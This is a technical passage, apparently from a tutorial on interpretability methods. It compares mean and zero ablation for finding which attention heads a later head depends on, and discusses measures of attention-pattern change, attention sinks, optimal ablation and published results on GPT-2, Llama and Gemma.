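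A mean from general text contains nothing about such a puzzle, so ablation removes both the particular letters and the fact that the prompt is a list of labelled examples. Some of the damage may therefore come from losing the format. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with ten examples, ablating the 1% of heads with the strongest induction attention cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, while ablating random heads from the same layers as a control cut it only to 85.9%. The random heads also lost whatever they wrote about the format, so general damage cannot explain most of the drop. The study didn't measure how later heads' attention changed.

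Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a model that picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. They asked why Laya often follows the name when it conflicts with the description. They computed one mean per head, pooled over all token positions of 80 prompts from the task. This mean keeps the general character of the task, which Crosbie and Shutova's means lose, but it doesn't preserve position as theirs do, so the token that marks the start of an option receives the same replacement vector as a word in the middle of the text.

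The names were in their original places in all 80 prompts, but were moved onto the wrong descriptions in the test prompts. If some head writes whether a name fits its description, its mean will lean towards "fits", and ablation will add that signal to prompts where the names don't fit. That may be reasonable to test, but it isn't the same as removing the information. Ablating a single head changed how often the model followed the name by at most 8.8 percentage points, which is again a measure of output. Khan and colleagues used zero ablation as a robustness check.

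For a sweep, the best reference dataset usually resembles the test prompts in everything except the information being traced. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train language models to reason, likewise describes the ideal reference data as matching the test prompts in token position and template. But it scored heads on reasoning benchmarks, whose questions don't share a template, and the kinds of mean ablation feasible there often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. When no matched dataset exists, general text is a workable fallback, but ablating with its mean also removes everything the test prompts have in common.

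### Averages that depend on the token

One can also compute a separate mean for each token, averaging only over that token's occurrences. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) develops several averages of this kind. The simplest is a head's average output over every occurrence of a given token, such as "October", in a large body of text.

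Comparing a token-specific mean with an ordinary one can show whether a downstream head uses an upstream head for information about the current token or about the context. In the two-layer model described earlier, the induction heads' queries used some first-layer heads whose output depends mostly on the current token. An ordinary mean would remove that contribution, but a token-specific mean would keep most of it. A previous-token head's output varies between occurrences of the same token, so either mean would remove most of it. If ablating a head has a large effect with the ordinary mean and hardly any with the token-specific one, the downstream head probably uses it for information about the current token rather than the context.

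A still finer average depends on which tokens the prompt contains. Let $W_{st}$ be the average attention a head pays from token $s$ to token $t$ in texts where $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$ the average vector the head would carry over from $t$. For a prompt $X$ in which no token repeats, the replacement is

$$\hat z_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\;\mu_t$$

If a prompt contained just two tokens, with average attention of 0.3 and 0.1, the replacement would give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This is a partial ablation because the result still depends on the prompt's list of tokens. It removes their order and anything else specific to the context. At the extreme, averaging only over copies of the same prompt would leave the head's output unchanged.

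Adler and colleagues used these averages, which they call mean fields, to replace all the heads at once in three Pythia models, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout training. The models had 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Until about training step 100, the replacement raised the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, although the unmodified models' loss had already fallen by more than three nats. The effect of the replacement began to grow around step 128, rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form, and kept growing afterwards. By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but all three had similar losses with the averages in place.

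The experiment measured loss, but the result suggests that what such an average removes matters little very early in training and a great deal in a trained model. A sweep using these averages on a checkpoint from step 100 would probably find almost no earlier heads that the later head relies on.

Fine-grained averages need a lot of data. Adler and colleagues estimated theirs from about two million tokens of text, but still replaced the heads' outputs only at the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up 65% of positions for Pythia. Many names and technical terms fall outside that list, so a sweep that depends on them would need a purpose-built dataset.

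### Two meanings of "mean ablation"

Some papers use "mean ablation" for a different operation. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested whether induction heads help models recall lists in order. They say they follow Crosbie and Shutova, but they describe setting an ablated head's attention *scores* to their mean value, whereas Crosbie and Shutova replaced the head's activations.

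Averaging a head's attention scores is very different from averaging its output. If a query position has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three keys, setting each to their mean of 0.67 gives every key a weight of one third. The head can no longer attend to some tokens more than others, but it still outputs an average of the values from the current prompt. A previous-token head would still pass on a little information about the previous token, mixed with information about all the others. Averaging the scores therefore tests whether it matters which tokens the upstream head attends to. A sweep has to replace the output itself, because otherwise a downstream head can still use the information in that average. When a paper reports mean ablation, it is worth checking what the researchers averaged.

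### Checking the choice

The simplest check is to run the sweep with two reference datasets and compare the results, which roughly doubles the cost.

It helps to begin with two halves of the same dataset. If the top heads change places between the halves, the means are too noisy and need more prompts. After that, one can compare two different kinds of data, such as three-name sentences and general text. Call their means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. For any prompt,

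$$u(x) - \mu_B = \big(u(x) - \mu_A\big) + \big(\mu_A - \mu_B\big)$$

so ablating with $B$ removes what ablating with $A$ removes, plus a vector that is the same for every prompt. Any disagreement between the two sweeps comes from that fixed vector. If a head has a large effect with general text but none with three-name sentences, it supplies something that all the task sentences share, such as the fact that a name is due. If its effect is large with both, it probably supplies information that differs from one sentence to the next.

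Agreement between two means is reassuring but not conclusive. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) treats mean ablation as a much weaker version of an ideal test, under which a component is irrelevant only if any value it takes on the training text could replace its output.

Effect sizes need comparing as well as ranks. Ablating with a mean over general text usually removes more information, including what heads write about grammar and format. This can increase the effects of other heads, so a head can drop from third place to twentieth even though its own effect hasn't changed.

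## Measuring the change in the later head's attention

Each run in a sweep gives a new attention pattern for the downstream head. Ranking the upstream heads requires a single number for how far each new pattern is from the clean one, and the choice of formula can change the ranking.

Below, $A_{ij}$ is the clean attention weight from query position $i$ to key position $j$, and $\tilde A_{ij}$ is the same weight after ablation. From here on, $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score that enters the softmax. GPT-2 small divides scores by 8, so a change of 8 in an unscaled score is a change of 1 in $s_{ij}$.

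### The weight on a chosen token

The most direct measure is the drop in the weight on the target token $t$:

$$\text{drop} = A_{it} - \tilde A_{it}$$

If the last token gives "Mary" a weight of 0.7 before ablation and 0.3 after it, the drop is 0.4. If the tokenizer splits the name, one can add up the weights on its pieces. The drop doesn't show where the lost attention went or whether attention moved among the other tokens.

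The drop in attention can also be negative. S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to John, so ablating one should increase that attention. If a researcher chose John as the target and sorted the upstream heads from largest drop to smallest, the S-Inhibition Heads would be at the bottom of the list. Ranking heads by the absolute size of the change and listing the sign alongside is safer.

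For induction heads, a repeated sequence supplies a target at almost every position. Bajaj and colleagues repeat a sequence of $N$ tokens and average the weight that each token in the second copy gives to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=1}^{N-1} A_{N+m,\,m+1}$$

This is the induction score, which runs from 0 to 1. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses a similar prefix-matching score to follow heads through training. In GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues report scores of 0.90 to 0.93 for three induction heads and 0.45 for L9H9, one of the Name Movers.

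Researchers usually compute the induction score once, on the intact model, to decide which heads to ablate. In a sweep, one would recompute it for the downstream head after each ablation and record how much it fell. The score covers only one behavior, so L9H9 could lose most of its attention to Mary while its score barely changed.

### Saturation

The softmax flattens out as a weight approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the downstream head can attend to three tokens with scores of 10, 1 and 0, and three earlier heads each contributed 3 of the first token's 10. The table shows the effect of removing these contributions one after another. The next part explains the measures in the last two columns.

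| Heads removed | First token's score | Its weight | Relative attention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.9998 | 9.5 | 8.69 |
| One | 7 | 0.997 | 6.5 | 5.69 |
| Two | 4 | 0.936 | 3.5 | 2.69 |
| Three | 1 | 0.422 | 0.5 | −0.31 |

A sweep removes one head per run, so each of the three heads would have a measured effect of about 0.003. But removing all three together would reduce the later head's attention to the first token by more than half.

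For small changes in the scores, the derivative of the softmax gives the change in the target's weight:

$$\Delta A_{it} \approx A_{it}\Big(\Delta s_{it} - \sum_{k \le i} A_{ik}\,\Delta s_{ik}\Big)$$

If only the target's score changes, this reduces to $A_{it}(1 - A_{it})\,\Delta s_{it}$. The multiplier is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but about 0.00017 at 0.9998, so the same small change in score moves the weight nearly 1,500 times less at the higher weight.

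Franco and colleagues use this derivative in their tracing method. They scale all the scores up together from zero to their actual values in 64 steps, evaluate the derivative at each step, and add up the effects. A head that pushes the weight from 0.4 to 0.9 early on the path still gets credit, even if its contribution makes no difference once the scores reach their actual values.

### Scores relative to the other keys

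Measuring the score instead of the weight avoids saturation, since each removal in the table lowers the first token's score by 3. But the raw score leaves out the competing keys, which also affect the weight, as with heads B and C in the earlier toy case.

The score therefore has to be compared with those of the other keys. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. For this purpose Franco and Crovella define relative attention, which is the target's score minus the average score of all the other available tokens:

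$$r_{it} = s_{it} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{k \le i,\; k \ne t} s_{ik}$$

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the relative attention. Relative attention is also linear, so it can be split exactly into contributions from earlier components, unlike a softmax weight. If the target has more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive.

The reverse doesn't hold. With scores of 2, 5 and −10, the first token's relative attention is 4.5, which seems high, but its weight is only 0.047 because nearly all the attention goes to the second token. The average counts the third token's score as much as the second's, even though the third token gets almost no attention. If an ablation raised the third token's score from −10 to −4, relative attention would fall by 3, but the attention pattern would hardly change.

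Franco and colleagues report that Franco and Crovella's linear measure brought irrelevant components into their traces, and replaced it with the true softmax weight. On the Mary and John task in the model Gemma-2 2B, the average traced circuit shrank from 7,086 links to 215. The change of measure explains only part of this reduction, because the newer method also defines its candidate signals more narrowly.

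A sweep doesn't need linearity, because it runs the model again instead of dividing up a sum. It can use the log-odds of the target's weight:

$$\ln\frac{A_{it}}{1 - A_{it}} = s_{it} - \ln\sum_{k \le i,\; k \ne t} e^{s_{ik}}$$

This measure is also unaffected by a shift common to all the keys, and it falls by exactly 3 for each removal in the table. Unlike relative attention, it weights each competing key by the attention that key receives. It should be computed from the scores, because a weight very close to 1 may round to exactly 1 and make the left-hand side infinite.

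### Distances between whole patterns

Sometimes there is no single target, or the researcher wants to catch changes anywhere in the pattern. Three distances are common:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_j |A_{ij} - \tilde A_{ij}| \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j A_{ij}\ln\frac{A_{ij}}{\tilde A_{ij}} \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j (A_{ij} - \tilde A_{ij})^2}$$

Total variation (TV) is the easiest measure to interpret because it is the amount of attention that moved. A value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the head's attention moved to other positions.

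A few large changes in attention weights increase the $L_2$ distance more than many small changes with the same total. If 0.2 of the attention moves from one token to another, $L_2$ is 0.28. If the same amount moves from twenty tokens to twenty others, 0.01 each, $L_2$ is 0.06. Total variation is 0.2 in both cases. $L_2$ therefore suits heads that focus on a few tokens but understates changes in heads that spread their attention widely.

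KL divergence compares ratios, so small weights can dominate it. If a head choosing between two tokens changes its weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.020. If the weights change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, it is 0.036, although only about a tenth as much attention has moved. KL divergence also depends on which pattern comes first in the formula. Swapping the clean and ablated patterns in the second case gives 0.009.

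All three distances are unsigned, and none solves saturation. Removing one head in the table above gives a total variation distance of 0.003 and a KL divergence of about the same size.

### Attention to the first token

Many heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text when nothing else matches, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. Changes in the weight on the sink can dominate every measure above. Here are two ways in which an ablation might halve the attention to a target:

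| | First token | Target | All others | Target's share without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Attention retreats to the sink | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Attention goes to other tokens | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

In the second row, the ablated head had affected how much the downstream head attended to the rest of the text, but not how it divided that attention among the tokens. In the third row, the ablated head had affected the division. Both ablated heads are collaborators, and the last column distinguishes the two kinds. That column becomes unreliable when the sink takes nearly all the attention, because rescaling then magnifies small differences between very small weights.

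Discarding the first token altogether would be a mistake. Adler and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small (L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7) that attend mainly to the first token from 90–100% of positions. The heads can get only the same information from that token in every text, but the weight they give it changes smoothly with the position of the attending token, so their output also varies with position. Position explains 91% to 99.6% of the variation in this weight.

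Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) likewise argue in *Contribution Weights* that a sink does more than absorb spare attention. They find that the first token's value vector tends to point against those of the other tokens, so extra attention to the first token can cancel part of what the head would otherwise write.

The origin of the sink affects which heads a sweep can find. Franco and Crovella trace sinks on the Mary and John task to "control signals", which are at the attended token in GPT-2 and at the attending token in Gemma-2 2B. A sweep with per-position means leaves output at the first token unchanged, so it will correctly leave out a head that maintains a sink only by writing there.

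### Averaging over prompts

The order of averaging and subtracting doesn't affect a signed measure such as the drop, but it matters a great deal for a distance. Suppose ablation moves 0.4 of the attention from the first name to the second on half the prompts, and from the second to the first on the other half. The average pattern doesn't change, so the distance between the average patterns is zero, even though the average of the per-prompt distances is 0.4.

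A sweep should compute the distance on each prompt and then average the distances. The signed drop in attention to the first name would also average to zero here, so it is better to define the target by its role, such as "the name that does not repeat", than by its place in the sentence.

Averaging over query positions needs similar care, because a head may show the relevant behavior at only one or two of them. The typical size of a weight also depends on how many tokens are available. A weight of 0.1 is an equal share among 10 tokens but ten times an equal share among 100. Franco and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the number of available tokens, so that an equal share is always 1. In three models, they found a bend in the distribution of these scaled weights between 1.5 and 2.5, separating nearly even attention from unusually concentrated attention. They set their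 threshold by eye, but it is a reasonable way to choose which positions to include. With 20 tokens available and a threshold of 2.5, a position would be included only if its weight in the clean run exceeded 0.125. The choice should use only the clean run, so that the ablation doesn't affect which positions are included.

Confidence intervals should use the prompt as the unit of observation. Positions within one prompt share most of their context, so counting 50 positions as 50 independent observations makes the interval far too narrow. If 100 prompts give an average drop of 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.03 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.18. For skewed effects, or for distances, one can instead resample the prompts with replacement a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages. If the prompts come from 15 templates, resampling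 whole templates gives a more realistic interval.

To compare two upstream heads, one should subtract their effects prompt by prompt and compute a confidence interval for the difference, because some prompts are sensitive to almost any ablation. A confidence interval for a single head's effect, measured as a distance, will almost never include zero, since a distance cannot be negative and nearly every ablation changes the attention pattern a little. That interval shows how precisely the effect was measured, but not whether it is larger than the effect of an arbitrary head.

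### Position heads in GPT-2 small

Adler and colleagues measured how intervening on five early heads (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7) changed the attention patterns of all later heads. For any given current token, position explains 90–99% of the variation in the five heads' outputs. GPT-2's embeddings already supply each token's position, but these heads write it again, mostly along new directions in the residual stream.

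The experiment tested whether later heads read this second version. The researchers found 20 directions that capture 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined output. They removed the five heads' output along those directions but left the original position embeddings in the residual stream, and measured the $L_2$ change in each later head's attention pattern. The change was concentrated in the heads of layer 2 and shrank in deeper layers.

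Heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, so the changes in layer 2 must come from the four layer-1 heads and not from L2H7. Adler and colleagues adopt the natural interpretation that layer-2 heads are the main users of the rewritten position information. The fading in deeper layers is harder to interpret. Deeper heads may not use that information, but the $L_2$ distance would also be small for a head that uses it but has a saturated or very diffuse pattern. Recording the scores as well would help distinguish these cases.

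This experiment completely removed part of the output of five heads at once, whereas a mean-ablation sweep would replace the output of one head at a time with an average. It therefore identifies a group of early heads and the layer that responds most, but not which later head relies on which earlier one. Four more runs of the same kind, each changing a single layer-1 head, would begin to show this.

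The researchers also measured the model's loss, which rose by 0.0117 nats. The increase was largest for tokens inside numbers, at 0.028, and close to zero for punctuation. Removing the same directions from layer-1 heads that don't write along them raised the loss by only 0.0003, and removing 20 random directions raised it by 0.0011. These comparisons show that the information matters for prediction, but not how far the later heads' patterns would have moved under either control.

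### When to measure the output as well

A change in the downstream head's pattern need not change the model's output. Attention may move between two tokens from which the head copies nearly the same vector, or later components may make little use of what the head writes. Let $v_j = (W_V W_O)^\top x_j$ be the vector the head would carry over from position $j$, and $o_i$ its total output at position $i$. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a token's contribution as

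$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The contributions sum to one, but some can be negative. A heavily attended token contributes little if its vector is short or nearly at right angles to the output. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked tokens by several measures and deleted the value vectors of the highest-ranked ones, except those of sinks. Contribution was the best predictor of how much the deletions harmed the models' predictions, and attention weight alone was the worst.

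*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an extreme case, from a transformer trained on a problem in number theory. Input positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. But replacing position 31, which received almost none, changed the output most, and position 11 was not among the ten positions with the largest effect.

Output accuracy can't replace the attention pattern as a measure, because accuracy alone can't show which heads supply the information and which use it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated previous-token heads and induction heads, and in both cases accuracy on repeated random tokens fell close to zero. The induction heads' attention patterns could distinguish the two cases. Ablating an induction head leaves its own pattern unchanged, because the model computes the pattern before the head's output, but ablating the heads it relies on should change the pattern.

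If the question is only why a head attends where it does, its pattern is enough. To argue that the dependence matters for the model's behavior, one also needs the output. A cheap first step is to combine the new pattern with the clean values:

$$\Delta o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (\tilde A_{ij} - A_{ij})\, v_j$$

If this vector is small compared with $o_i$, the change in attention hardly alters what the head writes. If it is large, one can copy the altered attention pattern into an otherwise intact run and measure the effect on the output, for example the change in the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits. Letting the ablated run continue to the end would also include the upstream head's other effects on the output.

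### A default pair

For most sweeps, a good default is to record the drop in both the target's weight and its log-odds. Both are positive when the ablation reduces attention to the target. The drop in weight shows whether the head's attention moved, but it misses contributions to a saturated pattern, which the drop in log-odds reveals. The weight is still needed because log-odds exaggerate trivial changes near zero. For example, a fall in weight from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, which is more than a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 does.

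The ranking should use the drop in the later head's attention weight on the target token. If the clean weight is high, heads that change only the log-odds should go on a separate list, because ablating several of them together may reveal a dependence that can't be detected by ablating one at a time. If no single token is the natural target, total variation can replace the drop in weight, with the largest changes in individual weights listed beside it to show where the attention went.

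## Mean ablation compared with zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference dataset, which is one reason many knockout studies use it. Unlike mean ablation, it removes the upstream head's average output $\mu$ along with the part that varies. Any difference between their results therefore comes from $\mu$, and one can work out when $\mu$ affects an attention pattern.

### When the average changes the pattern

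As before, $u_j$ is what the upstream head writes at position $j$, and $z_j$ is the rest of the residual stream there, so $x_j = z_j + u_j$. Take the simplest setting first. The upstream head affects the downstream head only directly, the model has no LayerNorm, and one mean $\mu$ replaces the output at every position. Zero ablation then turns $x_j$ into $z_j$, and the downstream head's score becomes

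$$s^{\text{zero}}_{ij} = z_i^\top \Omega z_j$$

Mean ablation turns $x_j$ into $z_j + \mu$, which gives

$$s^{\text{mean}}_{ij} = z_i^\top \Omega z_j + \mu^\top \Omega z_j + z_i^\top \Omega \mu + \mu^\top \Omega \mu$$

The last two terms don't contain $j$. They add the same amount to the score of every key, so the softmax cancels them. The only difference that can affect the pattern is

$$\mu^\top \Omega z_j = \mu^\top \Omega\,(x_j - u_j)$$

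An earlier head's average output can change where the later head attends by acting through the query. When the same average is added to every key, it shifts all of a query's attention scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change where the head attends.

So the choice between zeros and a mean should matter little for an upstream head that affects a later head through its keys. A previous-token head that supplies an induction head's keys is an example, provided its average output doesn't also affect the induction head's query. The choice can matter much more for heads that act through the query, such as the S-Inhibition Heads. If these heads add a fixed vector to the Name Movers' query on every text, zero ablation removes that vector along with the information about which name to avoid.

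Mean ablation and zero ablation should agree on the direct path between a particular pair of heads if $\mu^\top \Omega z_j / \sqrt{d_h}$ is nearly the same for every key. One can check this without running an ablation.

### What breaks this result

LayerNorm divides each stream vector by its own size. If $r_j$ is the size at position $j$, the average's contribution through the key becomes $z_i^\top \Omega \mu / (r_i r_j)$. This term varies with $j$, so the softmax no longer cancels it.

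Removing a head's output also changes the size of the stream vector. Suppose zero ablation makes the vector at the attending position 10% smaller, even though the head contributed nothing to any score. LayerNorm then scales up what remains, and every score grows by about 11%. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 4.44, 1.11 and 0, and the first token's weight rises from 0.936 to 0.955. Mean ablation causes less of this rescaling when most of the head's output is constant.

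Unlike GPT-2, many newer models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, use rotary position embeddings. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so $\Omega$ effectively becomes a different matrix $\Omega_{i-j}$ for each distance. A constant vector in the keys can then make the head favor tokens at certain distances.

The result also fails with per-position means, which are usually the better choice for a sweep. The key term becomes $z_i^\top \Omega \mu_j$, which varies with $j$ because the mean does. Mean ablation then preserves any positional information the head writes, while zero ablation deletes it. The two methods would probably give different results for the position heads in GPT-2 small, whose outputs depend largely on a token's position.

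Li and Janson leave the output at the first token unchanged, even when they ablate with zeros. In mean ablation, skipping the first token adds $z_i^\top \Omega \mu$ to the score of every key except the first. The common terms in the derivation cancel only if every key receives them, so this can move attention between the first token and the rest of the text.

Finally, most pairs of heads have other components between them. An MLP that receives $\mu$ produces a different output from one that receives zeros, so the two ablations also produce different values of $z_j$. The derivation is exact only for neighbouring layers of a model without MLPs. In other models it is a first approximation, and a large departure from it suggests that LayerNorm or an intermediate component is involved.

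### A head that always writes the same vector

The earlier toy case has scores of 4, 1 and 0, with a weight of 0.936 on the first token. Here, an upstream head writes the same vector at every position of every text. In the downstream head's query, this vector matches the first token's key and adds 2 to its score, but adds nothing to the other two scores.

Zero ablation removes those 2 points, so the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the first token's weight drops to 0.665. Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average, which is the same vector, so the weight stays at 0.936. A sweep with zeros would rank this head near the top of the candidates, while a sweep with means would give it an effect of exactly zero.

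Since a head with a constant output doesn't count as a collaborator, the mean gives the right answer here.

Real heads often have such a constant part. In GPT-2, each head adds a fixed bias vector $b_V$ to every value it computes. The attention weights sum to one, so the head's output contains the same vector $W_O^\top b_V$ on every input. This vector can be moved out of the head and into the bias of the whole attention layer without changing the model's output. TransformerLens, a popular library for these experiments, can do this when it loads a model. Zero ablation then gives a different result, because it no longer removes the bias along with the rest of the head's output. Mean ablation gives the same result either way. This is a strong reason to prefer it, since a measure of what a head relies on shouldn't depend on where the bias is stored.

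Mean ablation can also reveal a dependence that zero ablation misses. Suppose an upstream head writes nothing on the test prompt, but its average over the reference dataset would add 2 to the second token's score. Zero ablation has no effect because it replaces zeros with zeros. Mean ablation changes the scores to 4, 3 and 0, and the first token's weight drops to 0.721. The downstream head attends as it does partly because the upstream head writes nothing on this prompt.

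### Deletion and spoofing

An ablation can change the attention pattern without removing anything useful. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of other components, so that later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training.

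A classifier might have two possible inputs and rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information disappears, the best the model can do is give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The measured effects are very different even though the component is equally important in both cases.

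Zero ablation can badly mislead later components by giving them a value the head never produces. Suppose a head's output along some direction is always between 3 and 5, with a mean of about 4. Mean ablation replaces the output with that mean, which is a plausible value. Zero is at least 3 away from every real output, while real outputs differ from each other by at most 2, and a later MLP may respond to zero in ways unrelated to the head's normal role.

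Mean ablation can also spoof later components, because the mean may be a vector the head never writes. For example, if a head writes one vector after names and a very different one after verbs, its mean is a blend of the two. Li and Janson point out that the components of a network nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination of values that would never occur naturally. The mean usually disturbs the network less than zeros do, but *Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of which kinds of information components carry, is too generous when it describes mean ablation as the standard way to delete a component without this kind of disturbance.

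Zero would be a neutral value in a model that had learned to treat it as a sign of missing information. Training with dropout, which switches off random components, can produce such a model. But Li and Janson note that dropout also encourages the same computation to be spread over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does. Retraining a model to make the test fairer also changes the model one wanted to understand.

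### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(X)$ is the intact model's output, $\mathcal{M}(X, a)$ is its output when the constant $a$ replaces the component's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two differ. In practice, $a$ starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent. Using the resulting constant is called optimal ablation.

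No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the constant $a^*$. A random replacement, such as the component's output on another prompt, is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Since $a^*$ carries no information about the input, any additional damage from another such replacement must come from spoofing.

The table compares the methods in Li and Janson's single-component ablations on the sentences about Mary and John. The gap is again the KL divergence in the model's output, not a change in any later head's attention. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison. It replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

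| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, for the median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Output on a random prompt | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Zero ablation does worst in every column. For the median component, replacing the zeros with a better constant removes about 89% of the gap that zero ablation measures. Replacing the mean with a better constant removes 67% of the gap that mean ablation measures, which is also large. For a sweep, the ranking of the components matters more than the size of the effects, and mean ablation's ranking is much closer to counterfactual ablation's than zero ablation's is.

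Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, though. Its replacement sentence shares most of its words with the original, so it may retain information that the other methods delete. Li and Janson think the optimal constant may better isolate the effect of deleting information.

The mean is the best constant when the rest of the computation responds linearly to the component, in a way that doesn't depend on the component's value, and the error is a squared distance. An attention score is linear in what an upstream head adds to the query, so the mean is a reasonable choice for that path. But the softmax that follows and the MLPs between the two heads are not linear.

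To use optimal ablation in a sweep, one would train each constant to minimise the change in the downstream head's pattern rather than in the model's output. A head that always writes the same vector would then correctly have no effect, because that vector would be its optimal constant. But this takes much more computation than mean ablation. The same means can be used for every downstream head, but constants trained for one may not suit another, and a single downstream head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small would need 60 separate optimisations.

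Optimising the constant also carries a risk. Li and Janson acknowledge, for whole circuits, that a well-chosen constant may activate a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task. Similarly, a trained constant could restore the later head's original attention pattern by an unusual route, making an earlier head it relies on look unimportant. It seems best to reserve optimal ablation for the few heads whose results under zero and mean ablation conflict.

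### A feature that one head seemed to drive

A small experiment from 2026 shows that mean ablation and zero ablation can conflict sharply. A researcher working in their spare time trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. A sparse autoencoder describes each residual stream vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. One feature responded when a recently seen word or phrase occurred a second time.

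The researcher ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time to find which attention head drove the feature. The test used 2,000 sequences in which a token pair "A B" appears and "A" appears again later. The table shows how the feature's activation changed.

| Head ablated | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 appeared to drive the feature, and the researcher had half drafted an account of a circuit with one head and one feature. With mean ablation, ablating any of the heads didn't reduce the feature's activation. But the two methods agreed that ablating head 6 reduced a different feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, by about 30%.

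The researcher attributes the conflict to the unnatural effect of zeros, since no head outputs exactly zero in training. A simpler explanation, at least as likely, is that head 3's average output raises the feature by a roughly fixed amount, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves. Head 3 could do this because these heads write directly into the stream that the autoencoder reads, with only one MLP in between. It would then be a real case of the constant head described above, and the model need not be behaving strangely.

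The mean ablation result also has a weakness. The averages came from the test sequences, which all contain a repeated token, so they may have preserved some of what head 3 writes about the repetition. Using averages from sequences without repetition, as Catruna and Radoi did, would show whether this affected the result.

The experiment covers one layer of one model. Repeating it with two more autoencoders gave the same qualitative result, but the percentages come from a single run. The researcher also measured a learned feature, not an attention pattern. A feature's activation is close to a linear function of what the head writes, so a constant contribution changes it directly, whereas a softmax cancels any contribution that all the keys share. The conflict could therefore be smaller for attention. The researcher didn't try resample ablation, which would have been a useful third method to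 compare.

The write-up compares the result to Li and Janson's, and says they found that the three common methods disagree by a factor of 3 to 10 on the task about Mary and John. Li and Janson's table doesn't support this. The average gaps are 0.0584 for zeros, 0.0405 for means and 0.0559 for random prompts, so the largest is only 1.4 times the smallest. For the median component, the table does show a factor of about 3 to 9, but it is between each of these methods and the optimal constant. The averages could still hide larger disagreements, because a few components with very large effects can dominate an average.

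### How often the two methods agree

Studies that remove a small number of components usually find that zero and mean ablation lead to similar conclusions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and general performance fell by 1.0% with both. The study otherwise used only zero ablation, so this result shows that heads chosen with zero ablation also matter under mean ablation. A search using mean ablation might have chosen different heads.

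*Beyond Importance* divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested how well the model recalled facts. The first MLP ranked highest under both mean and zero ablation. This is weak evidence about single heads, because each group was confined to one layer and the top-ranked group contained no attention heads.

The closest agreement between the two methods comes from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They ablated sets of heads and MLPs in five models and measured accuracy on six tasks. Their main experiments used zero ablation, and as a robustness check they repeated them with per-position means over altered versions of the prompts. Across 180 combinations of model, ablated set and test task, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Both methods also supported their main conclusion that removing the components that matter for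 one task harms other tasks about as much as that task.

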